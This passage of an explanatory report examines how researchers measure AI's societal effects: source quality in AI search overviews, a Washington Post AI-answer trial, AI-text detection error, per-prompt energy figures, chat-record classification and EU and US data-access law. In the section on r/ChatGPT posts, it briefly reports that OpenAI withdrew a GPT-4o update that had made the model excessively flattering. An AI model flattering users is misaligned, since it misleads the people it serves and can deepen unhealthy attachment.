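Fewer clicks matter more if the overviews rely on poor sources, and two large audits of those sources had conflicting results. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025 and found that AI answers cited more low-credibility sources and fewer rarely visited websites than ordinary search did. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and found that the cited sites were more credible than the results displayed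 beside them. The audits differ in date, queries and credibility ratings. Aral and colleagues put sites into broad classes, whereas Xu and colleagues used a continuous score that separates a careful newspaper from a partisan one in the same class. It is therefore unclear whether Google improved its sources or Xu and colleagues measured them better.

Xu and colleagues broke the overviews into 98,020 separate claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11% of them. The pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims. For the other 7%, the researchers found nothing about the claim in the text they could retrieve, so those claims may still be true. A source's credibility had little to do with how faithfully the overview reported it.

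### AI answers inside the Washington Post

The Washington Post tested AI answers on some of its readers before launching them in its search. From 1 October to 7 November 2024, 26,639 readers who used the site's search box saw the usual list of articles, and 10,922 saw an AI answer with links to up to five Post articles above the same kind of list. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analysed the newspaper's records to find out whether AI answers confine readers to fewer topics and leave them with less in common.

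The researchers sorted the archive into 58 topics and calculated an effective number of topics for each reader. Someone who reads equally about four topics scores four, while someone who reads mostly about one of them gets a lower score. The average rose from 4.58 without AI answers to 5.55 with them. The ten most popular topics' share of the average reader's attention fell from 40.7% to 36.7%. Yet readers also had more in common, because the share who encountered at least one of the most widely read topics rose from 37% to 55%.

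These results depend on what counts as reading. The researchers count an AI answer as consumed once it appears on the screen, weight it the same as an article that someone opens, and infer its topics from the articles it cites. An answer that draws on five articles can easily cover more topics than one article, whether or not anyone reads it. When they count only opened articles, the spread of topics per reader does not change significantly, and the share of readers reached by the most widely read topics drops slightly, from 36.9% to 35.1%. Article reading did shift towards less popular topics, which is better evidence of a change in attention.

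It is also unclear how random the assignment was. The Post did not disclose its assignment code or the intended ratio between the groups, and the proportion of readers who got AI answers varied from day to day. The groups differed before anyone had searched. For example, 64% of readers without AI answers had entered through the home page, compared with 60% of those with them. These differences are small, but together they are larger than chance should produce in a trial of this size. The results hardly changed when Lee and colleagues compared readers who entered on the same day and adjusted for 12 earlier characteristics.

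Removing suspected bots excluded 23% of the group without AI answers and 17% of the group with them. This step deserves more attention than it gets, because the exclusions were based partly on how people searched, which the AI answers may themselves have changed. However, the imbalance existed before this step, and an error of this kind would have to be large to account for 29% more searches per reader.

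That increase is also the main reason not to apply the results to the web as a whole. Readers with AI answers opened fewer articles per search but searched so much more that they read about 6% more articles overall. The extra searches stayed within the Post's archive, so the newspaper kept the readers. A follow-up search on Google keeps the reader on Google, and in Agarwal and Sen's trial there were no extra searches to offset the lost clicks. The Post's answers also drew only on its own journalism, for people already on its site, in the weeks around a presidential election. A trial on one publisher's site cannot show whether AI answers concentrate readers on a few publishers.

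### Trust in the news

The 2023 framework's indicators for misinformation were public trust in the media and the prevalence of synthetic content. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025* found that 40% of people across 48 countries and territories trusted most news most of the time, the same share as in the two previous years. In the United States, Gallup found in September 2025 that 28% had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media, down from 31% a year earlier and the lowest it has recorded.

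The international figure shows no collapse in trust since ChatGPT appeared, and the American decline began decades earlier. Researchers cannot isolate AI's effect from either series, because no comparable public has gone without AI-generated content. AI could also have lowered trust while something else raised it, leaving the average steady. To detect such an effect, researchers would need to survey the same people repeatedly about their trust and their contact with AI content. Even then, a link between the two could arise because distrustful people notice more fakes.

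### Counting AI text with an imperfect detector

Prevalence is easiest to measure where the publisher labels the content, as Google does with its overviews. Even there, the answer depends on which searches one counts:

| Study | Period | Searches | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | March 2025 | Those of 900 US adults | 18% |
| Aral and colleagues | 2025 | A fixed set of queries, US results | 67% |
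| Agarwal and Sen | January–February 2026 | Those of US desktop Chrome users | 42% |
| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | Trending US queries | 13.7% |

Few of Xu and colleagues' trending queries were questions, but Google showed an overview for 64.7% of those. Their low overall figure therefore does not mean that Google had cut back on overviews.

Most AI text carries no label, so researchers rely on detection software. The most useful measurement for news comes from *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025), which examined 186,000 articles that about 1,500 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. A detector classed about 9% of them as partly or wholly AI-generated.

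A detector makes two kinds of error, and they distort the total in opposite directions. Let p be the true share of AI articles, s the share of AI articles that the detector catches, and f the share of human articles that it wrongly flags. The measured share is then

m = p × s + (1 − p) × f, so p = (m − f) / (s − f).

Suppose that a detector flags 9% of articles, catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human articles. These error rates are invented and do not describe the detector in the newspaper study. The true share of AI articles is then (0.09 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 9%, because the two errors cancel out. If the detector instead wrongly flags 5% of human articles, the true share is only 4.7%, and people wrote more than half of the flagged articles. If it wrongly flags 1% but catches only 60% of AI text, the true share is 13.6%. False alarms distort the estimate most when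 AI text is rare, because there are more human articles to flag by mistake.

Researchers can estimate a detector's false alarm rate by running it on articles from before November 2022, nearly all of which were written by people. The rate of missed AI text is harder to estimate because it changes with each new model and with how much a human editor rewrites. If newer models are harder to detect, the measured share of AI-generated articles can stay level while the true share rises. There is also no agreed threshold for how much of an article a chatbot must write before it counts as AI-generated. The total may include both an accurate report that a journalist polished with ChatGPT and an invented one, so even a perfect detector would not measure how much AI text misleads readers.

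## Energy use and chat records: what outsiders cannot measure without company data

The 2023 framework divides responsibility for evaluation according to who is best placed to do it. Developers should test what their models can do, and companies that build applications should study how people interact with them. For systemic impact, Weidinger and colleagues often prefer governments and other third parties, who know fields such as public health and can follow them for years. But they also say that application companies are in a key position to evaluate systemic impact, because they may have proprietary data on how consumers use a system. Much of the evidence that outsiders need is therefore held by companies. Researchers on jobs and news used payroll records, government registers and browser extensions instead of company data. Such substitutes are harder to find for electricity use and private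 conversations with chatbots.

### What Google's 0.24 watt-hours includes

In August 2025 Google published *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study based on measurements from its own data centres. It found that the median text prompt to Gemini Apps, Google's AI assistant, used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025. The specialised AI chips used 0.14 Wh, the processors and memory that support them 0.06 Wh, machines kept idle for busy periods and breakdowns 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other building overheads 0.02 Wh. Many earlier studies counted only the AI chips. A similarly narrow method, applied to Google's most efficient data centres, would have given 0.10 Wh.

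The measurement leaves out training, data storage, networks outside Google's data centres and the user's own device. It covers only text prompts, not generated images or video. ITPro criticised the omission of training and pointed out that nobody had independently verified the data. Mytton noted in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that Google's paper doesn't precisely define a prompt.

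Google's published median is the average energy per prompt for one model, not the middle value from measurements of individual prompts. Google calculated this average for each model behind the assistant, ranked the models by it, and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of prompts go to a small model averaging 0.2 Wh and 40% to a large one averaging 1 Wh. Google's method gives 0.2 Wh, but the average over all prompts is 0.52 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few very demanding prompts distort the average. That is a good reason to use the median to describe a typical prompt, but calculating total energy use requires the average.

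Other estimates for ordinary chat are similar. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a Microsoft Research study, estimated a median of 0.31 Wh per query. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query but did not explain how it was calculated. In *TokWatt*, a database of 134 published estimates, Bahi (2026) found that five estimates for standard chat systems all lay between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. But among the sources in the database, only Google, OpenAI and the French company Mistral publish figures per query, and Mistral's cover emissions and water rather than energy.

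### Why a prompt figure does not give a company's footprint

A hypothetical billion prompts a day at 0.24 Wh each would use 240 megawatt-hours a day, an average of 10 megawatts. Bahi cites a projection that all the world's data centres will average 64.5 gigawatts in 2026, more than 6,000 times as much. If people used AI only for short text chats, its electricity use would be minor.

Software engineers increasingly use agents, programs that carry out a task by calling a model many times. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, 2026). His 1,138 prompts set off more than 14,000 model calls. He estimates that these calls used about 170 kilowatt-hours, or 150 watt-hours per prompt, roughly 600 times the usual figure for a chat prompt.

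Hausfather knew exactly how much text the model processed, because Claude Code keeps a log on the user's computer. He had to assume how much energy that took, since Anthropic publishes no figures. About 96% of the text was earlier material that the agent reread at each step. Rereading takes less energy than processing new text, but nobody outside the company knows how much less, so his estimate ranges from 60 to 290 Wh per prompt. He is also an unusually heavy user. Bahi's database also gives 150 Wh for an agent task, but that figure comes from Hausfather's logs, so it does not confirm his estimate.

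Even so, a small number of agent tasks would change the total. If one prompt in a thousand went to an agent at 150 Wh, a billion prompts would use about 390 megawatt-hours instead of 240. Companies don't publish how many of their prompts go to agents. Google used its total prompt count in the calculation but left it out of the paper, so outsiders can't work out the company's total even from its own per-prompt figure.

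Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled AI electricity use at an Australian university with 20,000 students. They estimated that it uses 17.3 megawatt-hours a year, with a range from 3.1 to 47.1. Multiplying a typical figure per prompt by the number of prompts that people type underestimated the total by a factor of about 3.4. This is because the median does not reflect the most demanding 10% of requests, which accounted for about 60% of the electricity, and because a single typed prompt can set off several model calls. The model assumes a particular mix of tasks, so the factor of 3.4 cannot be applied to Google as a correction.

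Company totals, by contrast, include too much. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's electricity use, water use and emissions all reached records in 2025. Elsworth and colleagues had reported a 33-fold fall in the energy used by the median Gemini prompt over the year to May 2025. Both can be true if use grows faster than efficiency, but Google's totals also cover its other services. To work out Gemini's share, an outsider would need the assistant's total energy use, which Google measured but did not publish.

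Without such data, researchers use models they can run themselves. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* measures open models on known hardware, matches each closed model to the open ones that perform most like it, and infers its energy use from theirs. The method is reasonable, but only the company could check the match. The dashboard's emissions estimates also depend on where the computing happens. By default, it assumes gas-generated electricity at 640 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour and a building overhead of 45%. Google's paper uses 94 grams and reports an average overhead of 9%. Those two differences alone make the dashboard's estimate of electricity emissions about nine times as high as Google's for the same computing (640 × 1.45 against 94 × 1.09). Users can change both settings, but they need to know the correct values.

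### Water, carbon and the area around a data centre

Google's figure of 94 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour partly reflects an accounting choice, because it credits the company for the clean electricity it buys. That makes it relevant to judging Google's purchasing. The grids that supply its data centres averaged 345 grams in 2024. Using that average would raise the electricity emissions of the median prompt from 0.023 to 0.083 grams.

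Elsworth and colleagues estimated water use by multiplying the energy used by the computers by 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, the average for Google's data centres. The result is 0.26 millilitres per prompt, about five drops, for the water consumed in cooling. Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, reports researchers' objection that the figure is far higher when it includes water used by power plants.

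Neither version describes the effect on a particular town. A litre of water matters more where water is scarce, and Google says that its new data centres in such places will normally use air cooling, which saves water at the site but can use more electricity. The power source also affects local air quality. Many planned US data centres would generate their own electricity, and according to The Climate Brink nearly three quarters of that capacity would burn natural gas. Google says that its data centre in Mesa, Arizona, runs on 86% clean electricity, but outsiders cannot tell from that figure how much electricity the site uses or when.

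A local study could use difference-in-differences, comparing changes in water levels, air pollution or electricity bills near a new data centre with changes in similar places without one. Public monitors and utility bills can supply these measurements. But to attribute a change to AI, the researcher also needs to know how much water and electricity the site uses and what share goes to AI, because the same building may also store photographs or run a bank's website.

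### What developers report, and why they report less

Energy is one of seven subjects in the survey by Reuel and colleagues, along with bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, privacy, financial cost and the labour of data workers and content moderators. They scored how much detail developers and outsiders reported on each subject. A report got 0 if it didn't mention the subject, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for a result with enough detail to interpret. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders averaged 2.64.

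The size of that gap is partly due to how the researchers found their sources. They included developers' release reports regardless of content, but found outside work by searching for evaluations of each subject, and accepted only peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards. An outside paper that covered none of these subjects would never have entered the sample. The scores also measure how detailed an evaluation was, not its quality.

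Developers now report less about their models' environmental impact than they did in 2022. The average score for environmental reporting was 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of that year. It fell to 0.5 a year later, partly recovered in 2024, and was down to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. Some quarters include only a few models, so the average can shift depending on which developers released one. But Reuel and colleagues also found that reporting became less detailed across successive models from the same company. Developers had reported environmental impact before, so a lack of methods can't fully explain the decline.

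The researchers interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers in September 2025. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies avoided looking bad by reporting nothing. Interviewees also described practical obstacles, including too few staff and a lack of good methods for some subjects. A developer that rents computing power may not know which grid it uses, because some providers won't disclose where the data centre is. Ten anonymous interviews can't show how common each reason is, but they suggest that asking for more transparency will not be enough where companies are better off not reporting.

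The survey leaves out effects on society. Measuring them requires post-deployment monitoring, which means continuing to collect data on how people use a released system and what happens as a result.

### Sorting conversations without reading them

OpenAI and Anthropic have both studied large numbers of conversations by having language models read them. In Anthropic's method, called Clio, Claude summarises each conversation without identifying details, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see descriptions of groups that are large enough to hide any one person. OpenAI's researchers remove personal information from messages, have a model assign each message to a category, such as writing help or practical advice, and then analyse the categories rather than the messages.

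An OpenAI study by Chatterji and colleagues (2025), quoted in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), found that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages related to companionship or social and emotional issues. At the billion messages a day OpenAI reported in December 2024, that would be 19 million messages daily. The percentage doesn't show how many people sent them or whether the conversations helped.

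As with the counts of AI-written news, false alarms can badly distort such a small share. If the classifier identified every emotional message but also wrongly labelled 1% of the others as emotional, the true share would be about 0.9%.

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series on how people and businesses use Claude, found that 97% of use through its API showed mainly automation, according to The Climate Brink. The API lets other companies' software call the model, and such software can be expected to delegate whole tasks. The figure does not measure how much of anyone's job AI has automated, and some of those tasks may be ones that nobody did before.

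Usage records like these are much larger and more detailed than a survey, but they cover only what people do with the product. They don't show whether a graduate failed to find a job or a user switched to a rival chatbot. If a customer-support firm uses Claude to answer emails, Anthropic can classify the emails but can't see whether the firm later employed fewer people.

### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

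Dai and colleagues looked for effects that nobody had thought to measure in advance. They collected 137,154 posts by 89,346 users of r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum, from December 2022 to November 2025. Software sorted the posts into 128 recurring themes without preset categories, and the researchers kept 86 after removing themes that were generic or about product news or images. A language model then labelled every post. For each theme, the researchers checked whether its share of posts began to rise or fall around any of twelve major model releases. They kept a turning point only if it appeared in at least half of 100 random resamples of the posts.

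Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support, and about emotional attachment to it, began rising almost immediately after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Dai and colleagues built a monitoring method that uses only the posts available at each date, and it would have detected the growth in emotional engagement by October 2024. GPT-4o's behaviour became a public issue only in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model excessively flattering.

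Reddit users are younger, more often male and better educated than the general population, and they post what seems worth posting. This selectiveness is a particular problem for a study that measures shares of posts, because posts about basic use became less common as ChatGPT became familiar. If a forum has 5 emotional posts and 95 others, and the others fall to 45, the emotional share doubles from 5% to 10% even if nobody has become more attached. Gradual familiarity does not easily explain a change just after GPT-4o's release, though, and Dai and colleagues cite a separate study of donated chat transcripts that also found emotional engagement growing. They do not claim to have proved that GPT-4o caused the change.

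Forum posts can give early warning of a problem, but a growing share of posts can come from few people, so someone with access to the company's chat records would have to find out how many users the problem affects. Even a small share of messages in those records can matter a great deal to the people who write them.

### Legal access and the objections to it

European law provides some access, but for narrower purposes than measuring AI's effects on society. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models' known or estimated energy consumption. They must give this information to the authorities on request but need not publish it. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show compliance. Signatories that develop the most capable models commit to monitoring them after release and giving independent evaluators access to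 the models, but not to records of their use. The risks that the code names specifically are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and do not include social effects such as fewer jobs for graduates.

The Digital Services Act provides more access to data. Since 29 October 2025, vetted researchers have been able to use its procedure to request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines, which are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has formally designated. Google Search is one, so researchers can request data about its AI Overviews. They can request data about a chatbot only if the Commission has designated it or it is part of a designated service. ChatGPT's search function is above the size threshold, with about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September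 2025, by OpenAI's count. The research must also concern risks listed in the Act, such as those to elections, public health and mental well-being. A study of emotional dependence on a chatbot would qualify, but a study of the chatbot's effect on hiring probably would not.

In the United States, the most relevant proposal on jobs is a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025. It would make large companies and federal agencies report quarterly on layoffs, hiring and unfilled posts due to AI. New York State has asked employers since March 2025 whether AI or automation contributed to a mass layoff. The payroll evidence suggests that a question about hiring would be more useful, because the gap for young workers opened in hiring rather than layoffs. The bill's count of unfilled posts would come closer to measuring this, but it relies on employers to know, and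 admit, why they didn't hire someone.

Companies have two serious objections to sharing more data. Conversations with chatbots contain medical details and business secrets, and removing names may not hide who wrote them. Competitors could also use prompt counts and energy data to work out how large a service is and what it costs to run. To address both objections, the Digital Services Act requires researchers to protect the data and lets a company propose another form of access if a request would expose trade secrets. Reuel and colleagues suggest legal protection for developers who report in good faith, and secure systems for submitting energy and computing data.

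A regulator or auditor could check a product's annual electricity use without seeing any conversations, which makes energy the easier case. Research on jobs needs information about individuals, but not what they wrote. With users' consent, a statistical office could link their earnings to records of how often they use AI, as Statistics Denmark did with survey answers, and publish only group results. The office's registers would also provide a comparison group of non-users, which no AI company has.
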